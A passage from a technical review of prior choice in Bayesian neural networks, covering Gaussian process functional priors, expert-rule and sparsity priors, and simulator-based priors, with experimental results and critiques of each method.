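A classifier may also receive images from classes absent from its training data. Ideally its confidence would then be low enough to alert the user. One measure of this is the probability that the network is more confident about a random familiar image than about a random unfamiliar one. When Izmailov and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on images of house numbers, this probability was 0.88 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.85 for the ensemble, but 0.99 for a method designed to detect unfamiliar images. A plain Gaussian prior with nearly exact inference thus gives a usable warning signal, though far from the best available.

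Silvestro and Andermann compared weight priors on this task in *Prior Choice Affects Ability of Bayesian Neural Networks to Identify Unknowns* (2020). They approximated the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of sampling methods that includes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The prior substantially affected how often a network confidently assigned an object to its correct class and how often it mistook an unknown object for a known one. No prior was best on every dataset, so they recommend trying several. Choosing among them requires examples of unknown objects, because accuracy on the known classes is not enough to decide. Those examples may not resemble the unknown objects that appear when the network is in use.

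## Experiments with Gaussian process priors on the network's function

None of the priors in those benchmarks encoded knowledge about photographs or film reviews. But a metallurgist may be confident that an alloy's strength changes gradually with temperature and stays within a certain range. This knowledge describes the function and is hard to translate into weights, because a single weight has no fixed meaning. Swapping two hidden units together with their weights leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of 50 units can represent the same function in 50! ways, or about $3 \times 10^{64}$. Researchers therefore express such knowledge as a Gaussian process, and they have found several ways to incorporate it into a network.

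### Kernels as statements of belief

The kernel $k(x,x')$ is the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs. The most common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

$$k(x,x') = \alpha^2 \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{\ell^2}\Big)$$

The amplitude $\alpha$ is the prior standard deviation of the function at any input. A metallurgist who expects the strength to stay within about 20 units of its typical value would choose $\alpha = 10$. The length scale $\ell$ determines how quickly the function can change. The function's values at two inputs a third of a length scale apart have a correlation of 0.89, which falls to 0.02 when the inputs are two length scales apart.

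These settings strongly affect which functions the prior favors. With an amplitude of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between the function's values at two inputs, the prior density is about 13,000 times higher at $(1, 1)$ than at $(1, -1)$, although 1 and -1 are equally plausible at either input alone. If the data contradict the length scale, they therefore have to provide strong evidence to outweigh the prior.

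| Belief | Where it enters the kernel |
|---|---|
| How far the function strays from its mean | Amplitude $\alpha$ |
| How quickly it changes | Length scale $\ell$ |
| How smooth it is | Family: squared exponential for very smooth functions, Matérn-5/2 for twice-differentiable ones, Matérn-1/2 for jagged ones |
| Whether it repeats | A periodic kernel with period $p$, in which inputs a whole number of periods apart have correlation 1 |

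Adding two kernels gives a prior over the sum of two independent functions, such as a slow trend plus a seasonal cycle. However, a Gaussian process cannot encode some beliefs, such as that a quantity is never negative.

### A periodic belief beyond the range of the data

Extrapolation shows most clearly what such a belief can do. Let the true function be $\sin(2\pi t)$, with $t$ in years, and suppose that there are 48 monthly measurements from $t=-2$ to $t=2$, with a noise standard deviation of 0.2. The simplest periodic kernel is

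$$k(t,t') = \cos\!\big(2\pi (t-t')/p\big)$$

It allows only waves of period $p$, with unknown height and timing. The Gaussian process formulas then give the following predictions.

| Kernel | Average prediction at $t=4$ (true value 0) | Coverage from $t=2$ to $t=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic, $p = 1$ year | 0.00 ± 0.08 | 95% |
| Periodic, $p = 1.02$ years | −0.46 ± 0.08 | about 15% |
| Squared exponential, $\ell = 0.25$ years | 0.00 ± 1.96 | nearly 100% |

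With the right period, the interval is narrow and correct, and it stays just as narrow decades ahead. A period one week too long gives an equally narrow interval around a wave that drifts out of step with the truth. The training data hardly reveal this error, because it raises the expected squared residual only from about 0.04 to 0.05, a difference that chance could easily produce with 48 measurements. The squared exponential kernel does not assume repetition, so its prediction returns to the prior, which is safe but useless. A compromise is to multiply the periodic kernel by a squared exponential one with a long length scale, which lets the cycle drift and widens the intervals with time.

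Alberts and Bilionis (2026), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, trained a network on four years of carbon dioxide measurements from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, using a prior for a rising line plus a repeating cycle, and predicted the next two years. The predictions continued the cycle, and their uncertainty grew with distance from the data. A network with independent Gaussian priors on its weights continued the cycle less well. But the two networks had different shapes, and the one with the periodic prior received sine and cosine features as inputs, so the prior may not explain all of the improvement.

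### Tuning the weight prior to match a Gaussian process

One way to give a network such a prior is to keep a distribution over weights but adjust it until the functions it generates resemble draws from the chosen Gaussian process. Flam-Shepherd and colleagues proposed this in 2017, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the mismatch:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{net}}\,\|\,p_{\text{GP}}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{net}}\big[\log p_{\text{GP}}(f)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{net}}\big[\log p_{\text{net}}(f)\big]$$

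The first term is easy to estimate from samples, but the second requires the density of the network's functions, which has no formula. Minimising the first term alone would shrink all the network's functions towards the most probable one, a flat line at zero, so the method has to stop early.

Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, replaced the divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It needs only samples, because it also equals

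$$W_1 = \max_{\phi}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{GP}}[\phi(f)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{net}}[\phi(f)]\Big\}$$

where $\phi$ is a scoring function whose slope never exceeds 1. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs, for example 70 training inputs and 30 random ones.
2. Draw 128 functions from the Gaussian process and 128 from the network's prior, and evaluate them at these inputs.
3. Train a small auxiliary network $\phi$ to score the Gaussian process draws as far above the network draws as the slope limit allows.
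4. Adjust the weight prior to reduce the gap in scores.

In Tran and colleagues' tests, the divergence-based methods improved the match for a few iterations and then made it worse, while the Wasserstein method kept improving it. The procedure never uses the training targets, so the result is still a prior. In its simplest version, it adjusts only the variances of the weights and biases in each layer, so the prior remains an independent Gaussian that any standard inference method can use.

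### Variational inference on function values

Sun and colleagues took a different route in 2019. They kept the Gaussian process as the prior and changed the objective of variational inference, so that it compares functions instead of weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid f)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(f)\,\|\,p_{\text{GP}}(f)\big)$$

Here $q(f)$ is the distribution over functions that results from the approximate posterior over weights. In each training step, the method evaluates the functions at a finite set of inputs and uses samples to estimate the gradient of the divergence.

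Burt and colleagues objected in 2020 that this divergence is infinite for most priors of interest. For example, a network with one weight, $f(x) = wx$, has the values $w$ and $2w$ at $x=1$ and $x=2$, so these values always lie on a line in the plane of possible value pairs. A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel spreads its probability over the whole plane and gives the line a probability of zero. The divergence is infinite whenever $q$ puts probability where the prior has none. For a network with $k$ weights, $k+1$ inputs are enough to cause this. With fewer inputs the estimate can be finite, but it depends on how many the user chooses and grows without limit as their number increases.

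Later methods avoid the problem, but each gives up either the exact objective or the full posterior over the network. In 2021, Ma and Hernández-Lobato used an ordinary network only to supply features for Bayesian linear regression. *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* (Ortega, Masegosa and Nielsen, 2026) describes two methods from 2022. Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a local linear approximation and compared distributions at a finite set of inputs, while Wild and colleagues replaced the divergence with a different measure of distance between Gaussian distributions. A 2024 method uses a regularised divergence that stays finite.

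### The function-space Laplace approximation

Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-Laplace*, avoid comparing distributions altogether. Their method first trains a single network with a penalty for functions that are implausible under the Gaussian process. With prior mean $\mu$, the training loss is

$$-\sum_i \log p\big(y_i \mid f(x_i,w)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(f_C-\mu_C\big)^{\top} K_{CC}^{-1}\big(f_C-\mu_C\big)$$

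where $C$ is a fresh random set of inputs in every step, called context points, and $K_{CC}$ holds the kernel values among them. Apart from a constant, the second term is minus the log density of the network's values under the Gaussian process. It takes the place of weight decay.

After training, the method approximates the network by a linear function of its weights around their trained values. It then computes the curvature of the loss, using many more context points than in training, and fits a Gaussian to the weights as in the ordinary Laplace approximation. Numerical errors can make the resulting variance far too large, so the method discards directions in weight space until the variance at the context points is no greater than under the prior. An exact calculation would also satisfy this limit.

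The belief applies only where there are context points. A periodic kernel makes the network's functions periodic within the region these points cover, so a user forecasting the next decade has to place some context points in that decade. *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source package that includes the method and lets users change the belief by changing the kernel.

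### Mercer priors and learned activations

Two more recent methods try to remove the costs of matching. Alberts and Bilionis write the kernel directly into the density of the weights. By Mercer's theorem, a kernel is a weighted sum of products of fixed patterns $\phi_n$, such as sine waves of increasing frequency:

$$k(x,x') = \sum_n \lambda_n\,\phi_n(x)\,\phi_n(x')$$

Each $\lambda_n$ is the prior variance of the amount of pattern $n$ in the function. The Mercer prior scores a weight vector by the amounts $c_n(w)$ that its function contains:

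$$\log p(w) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_n \frac{c_n(w)^2}{\lambda_n} + \text{constant}, \qquad c_n(w) = \int f(x,w)\,\phi_n(x)\,dx$$

A function gets a low probability if a low-variance pattern makes up a large part of it. The method needs no separate tuning stage and works with many architectures. The computation per step grows only in proportion to the number of weights, because the sampler can estimate the sum from a few random patterns and inputs. An earlier construction, the ridgelet prior, had to invert matrices, which takes computation that grows with the cube of the layer width.

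However, the patterns must be known, and Alberts and Bilionis found that the calculation became unstable beyond about 100 patterns for the squared exponential kernel. Rough functions may need more. In a test with Brownian motion, a jagged random path, 20 patterns accounted for 99% of the variance, but the network needed about 1,000 to match the fine detail. The Mercer prior also raises an unresolved theoretical question because it directly uses a density based only on the function. Cinquin and colleagues point out that such a density often has no finite total, because a network's weights can change without changing its function. They linearise the network partly for this reason.

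The activation determines the kernel of a very wide network, so Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2024), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, adjust the activation together with the weight variances until the network matches the target Gaussian process. Because wide networks are nearly Gaussian, the Wasserstein distance has a closed formula and the auxiliary scoring network is unnecessary. Learning only the activation was generally not enough, but learning both gave a clearly better match than tuning the variances alone. A single wide hidden layer with plain Gaussian weights could then match or beat the deeper networks and more complicated weight priors of Tran and colleagues. Sampling from the posterior is also easier for a shallow, wide network.

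### Comparisons with standard weight priors

Tran and colleagues compared matched and standard priors on CIFAR-10 photographs, using three convolutional networks, a stochastic-gradient sampler and no data augmentation. For some priors they fixed the variance of the weights, and for others they inferred a variance for each layer along with the weights. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL).

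| Network | Fixed variance, standard | Same, cold posterior | Fixed variance, matched | Inferred variance, standard | Inferred variance, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | 0.748 | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.721 | 0.695 |
| PreResNet20 | 0.498 | 0.396 | 0.429 | 0.409 | 0.381 |
| VGG16 | 0.581 | 0.540 | 0.518 | 0.435 | 0.413 |

Matching the prior to a Gaussian process improves the NLL in every comparison and raises accuracy by 0.5 to 1.9 points. But for all three networks, inferring the prior variances without a Gaussian process helps more than matching a fixed-variance prior to one. For PreResNet20, cooling the standard posterior also beats the matched fixed-variance prior.

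This suggests that much of the benefit comes from giving each layer a sensible scale. Another experiment also supports this. For a network with one hidden layer, a grid search over 6,561 combinations of prior variances found slightly better settings than matching did, though it used nearly three months of processor time. The target in the photograph experiment was also generic, a squared exponential kernel on pixel values with a broad range of length scales, and nobody has expert knowledge of that kind about photographs. The target contributed a prior whose functions do not assign nearly every image to one class.

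The gains were clearest when data were scarce or unfamiliar. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, the matched Gaussian prior did much better than the standard one. On corrupted photographs, PreResNet20 with the best matched prior beat an ensemble of five networks at every level of corruption. In a regression test with active learning, matching the fixed-variance prior reduced the final error by 8% on concrete data and 9% on protein data, but raised it by 4% on building-energy data.

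Cinquin and colleagues tested kernels that contain scientific knowledge. One task was to forecast carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa from 2009 to 2024 using earlier measurements. The other was to estimate ocean currents in the Gulf of Mexico from 20 simulated velocity measurements, with a kernel based on the physics of flow. Their reported expected log-likelihoods appear here with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

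| Method | CO₂: squared error | CO₂: NLL | Currents: squared error | Currents: NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, Gaussian weight prior | 28.3 | 16,140 | 0.032 | 126,845 |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 38.4 | 13,595 | 0.018 | 35.3 |
| Function-space Laplace | 8.9 | 6,015 | 0.017 | −0.28 |
| Gaussian process, no network | 35.7 | 2,124 | 0.013 | 0.51 |

For the currents, the kernel almost halves the error of the standard Laplace approximation and greatly lowers the NLL. The standard method's NLL of 126,845 means that its stated uncertainty was tiny compared with its actual errors. Part of the difference comes from a weak baseline, because the standard method used a fixed prior variance of 1 instead of a tuned one.

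The carbon dioxide results show that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a prior. Function-space Laplace had a quarter of the Gaussian process's squared error but almost three times its NLL, although both used the same kernel. Cinquin and colleagues attribute the higher NLL to the networks' underestimating the noise. Prior knowledge of the function improved the forecast but did not compensate for the wrong noise level.

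On images, the effect on calibration was small and inconsistent. For handwritten digits, function-space Laplace had an ECE of 0.002, compared with 0.013 for the standard Laplace approximation, but a single ordinary network achieved 0.003. For pictures of clothing, function-space Laplace had a slightly worse ECE than the standard method (0.018 against 0.014) but a better NLL (0.255 against 0.290).

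It also seemed to recognise unfamiliar images far better. When the network trained on clothing had to separate clothing from digits, a threshold on its uncertainty was right 99% of the time, compared with 80% for the standard method. That result used images of Japanese characters as context points. With random pixel values instead, the figure was 80%, so the gain came from showing the network other images during training and not from the kernel alone.

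Most of the differences between methods disappear on large datasets. Ortega and colleagues compared function-space methods with ordinary mean-field inference, using small networks instead of Gaussian processes as the function priors. On a small dataset about yachts, the NLL was 1.08 for mean-field inference, 0.30 for Sun and colleagues' method and 0.18 for Ortega and colleagues' method. On two large datasets, about songs and flight delays, the three methods differed by at most 0.01. Function-space methods can also give poor uncertainty estimates. On data about Boston house prices, one had an NLL of more than 4,000, against 2.76 for mean-field inference.

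Cinquin and colleagues also used their networks to guide a search for the input that gives the highest output. The kernel prior sped up the search when inputs had few dimensions, but it performed about the same as the standard Laplace approximation when they had many. Cinquin and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to find good function priors for high-dimensional problems.

### Is the result just a costly Gaussian process?

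A sceptic can object that this work is self-defeating. If a wide network has the same prior as a Gaussian process, its exact posterior is close to the Gaussian process posterior, which has a closed form. The network then adds computation and approximation errors to a problem that already has a solution. The results on ocean currents support this view, since the plain Gaussian process had the lowest squared error.

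One reply is that an exact Gaussian process has to factorise a matrix with one row per observation, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as much computation. The computation for drawing joint predictions grows similarly with the number of new inputs. By Alberts and Bilionis's formulas, a network with a Mercer prior starts to need less computation than a basic Gaussian process at somewhere between about 200 and 42,000 prediction points, depending on the settings. In Tran and colleagues' method, the computationally heavy step involves only the 100 or so inputs used for matching, however large the dataset is. This reply is weaker against sparse Gaussian processes, which reduce computation by summarising the data with a small number of representative points.

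The other reply is that a finite-width network can learn features from the data, while a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel cannot. In Cinquin and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, function-space Laplace reached 98.9% accuracy and an NLL of 0.043, compared with 93.0% and 0.301 for a sparse Gaussian process. Function-space Laplace's lower error on the carbon dioxide forecast is also consistent with this explanation.

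A network that beats the Gaussian process with the same kernel does so because it departs from that process, so the expert's stated belief only partly governs its predictions. In function-space Laplace, for instance, the uncertainty covers only functions that small changes to the trained weights can produce. An expert with a few hundred observations and a firm belief about the length scale or period would probably do better to use the Gaussian process itself. The network is more useful when the dataset is too large for exact Gaussian process inference, or when the kernel captures only some of the structure in the data.

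## Experiments with expert rules, sparsity beliefs and simulators as priors

A kernel describes how smoothly a function varies, but much expert knowledge takes a different form. A geneticist may expect only a few of several hundred genetic variants to matter. A doctor may have a rule about when to treat, and an engineer may have a simulator that is roughly right. Researchers have turned each of these into a prior for a neural network. Their experiments mostly test whether the knowledge improves predictions, and only occasionally whether the stated uncertainty is right.

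### How many inputs matter, and how much they explain

Genetic prediction is hard for neural networks because there are many inputs and the signal is weak. A single gene may explain only 1% of the variation in a trait, and a flexible network can easily fit the other 99% as if it were signal. *Informative Bayesian Neural Network Priors for Weak Signals* (Cui, Havulinna and colleagues, 2020) builds a weight prior from rough estimates, which geneticists often have, of the share of inputs that matter and the proportion of variance they explain.

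The share of relevant inputs enters through a switch $\tau_i$ for each input. If the switch is off, all the weights leaving that input are zero and the network ignores it. If it is on, the weights have a Gaussian prior. The usual version, the spike-and-slab prior, turns each switch on independently with probability $p$. With 400 inputs and $p = 0.05$, this amounts to expecting 20 relevant inputs, give or take about 4, which is more precise than most experts would claim. Cui and colleagues instead let the expert state any distribution $p_m$ for the number $m$ of relevant inputs, and then treat all sets of $m$ inputs as equally likely:

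$$p(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_D) = p_m(m)\Big/\binom{D}{m}, \qquad m = \sum_{i=1}^{D}\tau_i$$

For example, $p_m$ can be flat from 0 to 30 and fall steeply above 30, which makes the switches depend on each other. With 20 of the 400 switches on, the prior odds that a particular additional input matters are about 0.055, almost the same as under the independent prior. With 30 on, the odds drop to 0.007. Inputs with a real effect therefore make it harder for irrelevant ones to be included, because they count towards the 30.

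Cui and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 400 possible signals, 20 of them real. The new prior did no better than independent switches when there was little noise, but it was significantly more accurate when the signals were strong and the noise was at its highest.

The second figure, the proportion of variance explained (PVE), compares how much a function varies across the inputs with the noise variance $\sigma^2$:

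$$\mathrm{PVE}(w) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_x\,[f(x,w)]}{\mathrm{Var}_x\,[f(x,w)] + \sigma^2}$$

By this measure, independent standard Gaussian weights are an extreme prior. In the earlier ReLU network with four hidden layers, the inputs explain more than 99.9% of the variance in a typical draw from the prior if the noise variance is 1. To correct this without using the observed targets, Cui and colleagues draw many weight vectors from the prior, run the real inputs through each network and calculate the PVE. They then adjust the scale of the weights until the distribution of PVE values is close to the one the expert stated.

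A controlled test used seven public datasets, each with 100 irrelevant inputs added and enough extra noise that at most 20% of the variance was predictable. The table gives the proportion of variance explained on test data for four of them. The baseline is a Gaussian prior whose scales are inferred from the data.

| Dataset | Observations | No added knowledge | Number of relevant inputs | PVE | Both |
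|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yachts | 300 | 0.112 | 0.131 | 0.138 | 0.186 |
| Concrete | 1,000 | 0.081 | 0.092 | 0.106 | 0.116 |
| Robot arm | 8,100 | 0.132 | 0.150 | 0.136 | 0.153 |
| California house prices | 20,000 | 0.138 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.141 |

The combined prior performed best on five of the seven datasets. It helped most on the smallest dataset and made almost no difference on the largest, as expected of a prior that counts as a fixed number of extra observations. The prior knowledge was also sure to be correct, because the researchers had added the irrelevant inputs and the noise themselves.

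The genetic data came from 4,620 people in the Finnish FINRISK study. Cui and colleagues chose six genes that an earlier study had linked to substances in the blood, and used the variants in each gene to predict the level of one substance. For the prior, they assumed that fewer than 20% of the variants in a gene mattered and took the expected proportion of variance explained (PVE) from the earlier study. They trained on half of the people and tested on the other half, repeating this 50 times per gene.

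Adding the PVE belief improved accuracy for every gene. Without it, a network with a Gaussian prior could overfit so badly that it did worse than predicting the average for everyone. For APOA5, only the prior with both beliefs predicted better than the average did. For LIPC, which had the strongest signal, networks did well without the extra knowledge. For one other gene, an ordinary linear model was about as good.

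These results depend on which prior the knowledge is added to. The Gaussian prior with inferred scales was generally the strongest baseline on the unmodified public datasets, but networks using it detected no signal in the genetic data, even with both beliefs added. Networks using the horseshoe, a popular prior for problems with few relevant inputs, also detected none. Cui and colleagues left both priors out of the final comparison. They also scored only the average prediction, so the experiments do not show whether the networks' uncertainty was well calibrated.

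### Allowed and forbidden outputs

Experts can often say what the output should or should not be for certain inputs, even if they have no opinion about the rest of the function. Yang, Lorch and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating Interpretable Output Constraints in Bayesian Neural Networks*, express such a constraint as a region of inputs together with a set of allowed or forbidden outputs. They draw $T$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_T$ from the region and multiply the usual Gaussian weight prior by a score for each one:

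$$p_C(w) \propto p(w)\prod_{t=1}^{T} g\big(f(x_t,w)\mid x_t\big)$$

The score $g$ is high if the network's output respects the constraint. If the expert has a few candidate values in mind, $g$ can be a mixture of Gaussians centred on them. If the expert wants to forbid a range, $g$ can be a function that drops smoothly inside it. Any standard inference method can then use $p_C$ in place of the original prior.

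The number of sampled inputs, $T$, affects how strong the belief is. Doubling $T$ roughly squares the product of scores, so a network that violates the constraint throughout the region becomes far less probable, even though the expert is no more certain. A user therefore has to set $T$ and the steepness of $g$ together.

The constraint is soft because the calculation becomes numerically unstable when $g$ is exactly zero. Users who need a guarantee can discard posterior networks that break the rule. In a one-dimensional example with 100 networks, every network with the ordinary prior broke the rule, compared with only 4% of those with the constrained prior using five sampled inputs. In another example, the constraint made the predictive distribution much narrower near the constrained region and left it unchanged elsewhere. This narrowing comes from the rule, so a wrong rule would also cause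 it if no nearby data contradicted the rule.

Yang and colleagues then applied two clinical rules to records of intensive-care patients. The network predicted whether doctors should treat low blood pressure. Under the rules, doctors should always treat it if laboratory values indicate failing kidneys (high creatinine, high urea nitrogen and little urine) or a build-up of acid (high lactate and low bicarbonate).

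| Measure | Gaussian prior | Prior with clinical rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rule violations | 78.3% | 13.6% |
| Test accuracy | 73.8% | 70.6% |
| F1 score | 0.222 | 0.290 |

The F1 score is high when a model finds most of the patients who received treatment and raises few false alarms. Yang and colleagues describe the accuracy as equally high, but with 69,000 test cases the sampling error is only about 0.2 points, so the loss of 3.2 points is probably real. They deliberately chose rules for types of patients that were rare in the training data, so overall test accuracy is weak evidence of whether the rules are good.

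In another application, Yang and colleagues used the constraint to counteract labels that they considered racially biased. The labels came from COMPAS, a commercial system that scores the risk that criminal defendants will reoffend, and the network had to predict which of 6,172 defendants COMPAS had labelled as high-risk. The constrained prior favoured predictions that matched whether each person had actually reoffended within two years. With the ordinary prior, the network labelled 35.5% of African American defendants and 10.8% of other defendants as high-risk. With the constrained prior, it labelled 33.5% and 30.6%, and its accuracy on the COMPAS labels fell from 83.7% to 70.8%.

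A prior of this kind expresses what predictions ought to be, not what the user expects the labels to be. Its probabilities should not be calibrated against the labels, because the prior is meant to depart from them. Anyone who reports uncertainty from such a model has to say what the uncertainty refers to.

### Predicted values from an existing model

Scientists often have a formula or program that gives a rough prediction for any input without needing training data. Nisonoff, Wang and Listgarten (2022), in *Augmenting Neural Networks with Priors on Function Values*, combine such predictions with those of a Bayesian network. Let the network predict $\mu_N(x)$ with epistemic standard deviation $\sigma_N(x)$, and let the existing model supply a prior with mean $\mu_P(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_P(x)$. Treating the function's value at each input as a separate Gaussian gives

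$$\mu(x) = \frac{\mu_N(x)/\sigma_N^2(x) + \mu_P(x)/\sigma_P^2(x)}{1/\sigma_N^2(x) + 1/\sigma_P^2(x)}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sigma^2(x)} = \frac{1}{\sigma_N^2(x)} + \frac{1}{\sigma_P^2(x)}$$

This is the formula from the alloy example, with the network's prediction in place of the measurements. Suppose the prior is 0 ± 0.5. Close to the training data, where the network might predict 3 ± 0.1, the combined prediction is 2.88. Far from the data, where it might predict 3 ± 2, the combined prediction is 0.18. The method works only if the network's uncertainty is large where its predictions are unreliable, because an overconfident network would outweigh the prior where the prior is needed. As in the alloy example, the combined uncertainty does not grow when the prior and the network disagree.

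Nisonoff and colleagues tested the method on two protein datasets. The first records the brightness of 51,714 variants of a fluorescent jellyfish protein. They trained and validated on 3,000 variants with at most two mutations and tested on the rest, which have up to 15. The second records how strongly variants of another protein bind to an antibody. The simplest prior was a constant zero, because most heavily mutated proteins do not work. A richer prior used Rosetta, a biophysics program, to estimate which variants were stable, so that the belief in zero could be stronger for the unstable ones. They also predicted how well drug-like molecules dissolve, using a prior based on a formula that medicinal chemists use.

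The network in the following table is an ensemble of five. The last column gives $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e \cdot \text{error}^2)$, the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) that a Gaussian forecast with the same error and a single fixed width could achieve. An NLL far above this value suggests badly chosen widths.

| Task | Prior on values | Root mean squared error | NLL | NLL with the best fixed width |
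|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescence | none | 1.03 | 3.15 | 1.45 |
| Fluorescence | zero | 0.97 | 1.82 | 1.39 |
| Fluorescence | stability | 0.85 | 1.53 | 1.26 |
| Binding | none | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Binding | zero | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Binding | stability | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Solubility | none | 1.71 | 2.06 | 1.96 |
| Solubility | chemists' formula | 1.67 | 2.04 | 1.93 |

The priors improved error and NLL on all three tasks, and even the constant-zero prior helped considerably. For fluorescence, the network alone was severely overconfident, and the stability prior removed most of the excess NLL. For binding and solubility, the NLL was already close to the fixed-width value without the priors and moved slightly further from it with them, so the priors seem to have improved accuracy but not the quality of the uncertainty on these two tasks.

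Even for fluorescence, the source of the improvement is unclear. The formula can only reduce the uncertainty about the function, so the lower NLL must come from better mean predictions or from the separate estimate of the noise. Nisonoff and colleagues do not report coverage, which would help to identify the source.

They also compared the method with a simple regression on the predictions of the network and the prior, which uses the same weights for every input. The regression's NLL was worse than the network's on all three tasks, which supports their central idea that the prior's influence should depend on the network's uncertainty. However, they chose the width of each prior on validation data and used the measured labels to decide which Rosetta scores counted as stable, so the strength of the belief came partly from data.

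### Rules written as a loss

Some rules concern how the output responds to the input. For example, an image classifier should ignore the background. Sam, Pukdee and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors*, accept any rule that a user can write as a penalty $\phi(w,x) \ge 0$, which is zero if the network with weights $w$ obeys the rule at input $x$. Their algorithm has four steps:

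1. Write the penalty. For the image classifier, it is the squared gradient of the output with respect to the background pixels.
2. Collect unlabelled inputs $x_1,\dots,x_k$ and treat the rule as an observation that every penalty is zero, with Gaussian error of standard deviation $\tau$. This gives the distribution

$$p(w \mid \phi) \propto p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{k}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\phi(w,x_i)^2}{2\tau^2}\Big)$$

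3. Approximate this distribution by a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\sum_{j=1}^{r} v_j v_j^{\top} + \sigma^2 I$, using variational inference to fit $\mu$ and the vectors $v_j$. The rank $r$ was between 10 and 30 in the main experiments.
4. Use the fitted Gaussian as the prior for the labelled data, and sample from the posterior with a stochastic-gradient method.

The vectors $v_j$ let the weights vary together, which matters because a rule usually restricts combinations of weights. With independent Gaussians, most of the accuracy gain on the image task disappeared.

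Sam and colleagues tested small networks on three main tasks. DecoyMNIST contains handwritten digits with a background patch linked to different labels in training and testing, so a network that relies on the patch makes mistakes in testing. The intensive-care task applies the clinical rules from Yang and colleagues' experiment to a newer set of records. For this task, AUROC is the probability that the network ranks a random patient who received treatment above a random patient who did not. In the pendulum task, the network predicts the next state of a double pendulum with friction, and the penalty applies whenever the predicted energy increases.

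| Task and measure | Standard Gaussian prior | Prior from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| DecoyMNIST: accuracy | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| DecoyMNIST: background penalty | 1.06 | 0.44 |
| Intensive care: AUROC | 0.6981 | 0.6983 |
| Intensive care: rule penalty | 0.1624 | 0.1619 |
| Pendulum: absolute error | 0.0036 | 0.0041 |
| Pendulum: energy penalty | 0.0319 | 0.0025 |

On DecoyMNIST, the rule improved accuracy by nearly two percentage points. A prior that imitated a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel reached only 75.5%, because favouring smooth functions does not lead the network to ignore the background. On the pendulum, energy violations fell by 92%, but prediction error rose slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. Sam and colleagues explain that 18,000 labelled examples were already enough for accurate predictions.

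In the intensive-care experiment, the rule-based prior made practically no difference to the posterior. Before training, networks drawn from it had an average penalty of 0.0006, compared with 0.287 for the standard prior. After training on 2,000 labelled examples, the penalties were almost identical at about 0.162. Either the labels outweighed the rule, perhaps because doctors in the records often did not follow it, or the prior had too little weight because Sam and colleagues tuned its strength on validation data.

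A network can also incur a low penalty under the prior without encoding useful knowledge. For example, one that always predicts a motionless, hanging pendulum never violates the energy rule, and one that recommends treatment for everybody satisfies the clinical rules. The Gaussian fit in step 3 could settle near such trivial solutions, and the labelled data would then have to pull the network away from them.

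The paper reports no calibration measure in its main results or appendix, although it presents faithful uncertainty as one of the main reasons for using Bayesian networks. The appendix does compare them with ordinary networks that have the penalty added to their training loss. An ensemble of these ordinary networks reached 81.8% on DecoyMNIST, and its pendulum error of 0.00032 was less than a tenth of the Bayesian network's. The Bayesian network had fewer energy violations, with a penalty of 0.0025 against 0.0043. For someone who needs only accurate predictions that mostly follow a rule, the penalised ensemble looks like the better choice.

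The argument for the prior is then mainly practical. Users fit it once and can draw any number of posterior networks without computing the penalty again, whereas a penalised ensemble requires computing the penalty throughout each member's training. A hospital could also share a prior without sharing the patient data behind its rules. A prior applies only to the architecture it was made for, so Sam and colleagues tried several ways of transferring one to a larger network by matching the functions it generates. The best method preserved the rules well, but a simpler one that matched only the average function raised the pendulum penalty to 970, compared with 180 for a standard Gaussian prior.

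### Simulators with a discrepancy term

A simulator contains many rules at once, and its users usually know that some of them are only approximately right. The standard equation for a motor-driven pendulum with angle $\varphi$ is

$$\ddot\varphi = \frac{m g l \sin\varphi + C u}{I}$$

where $m$ is the mass, $l$ the length, $I$ the moment of inertia, $g$ the gravitational acceleration, $u$ the motor input and $C$ the motor's strength. An engineer may know each constant only within a range, and the equation leaves out friction and air resistance. Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, present a method called SIMPEL that allows for both kinds of error:

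1. Choose a set of inputs, such as combinations of angle, speed and motor input.
2. Draw the simulator's constants from their plausible ranges and run the simulator at these inputs.
3. Add a random function from a Gaussian process with mean zero. This is the discrepancy term. Its amplitude states how wrong the simulator might be, and its length scale states whether the errors are broad or local.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and fit a Gaussian to the resulting function values.
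5. Update a set of networks together with a particle method. Each update adjusts the networks' function values according to this prior and the data, and then translates the adjustment into a change in weights.

The process repeats from step 1 with new inputs until training ends. It requires only the simulator's outputs, not its equations, so the simulator can be any program the user can run.

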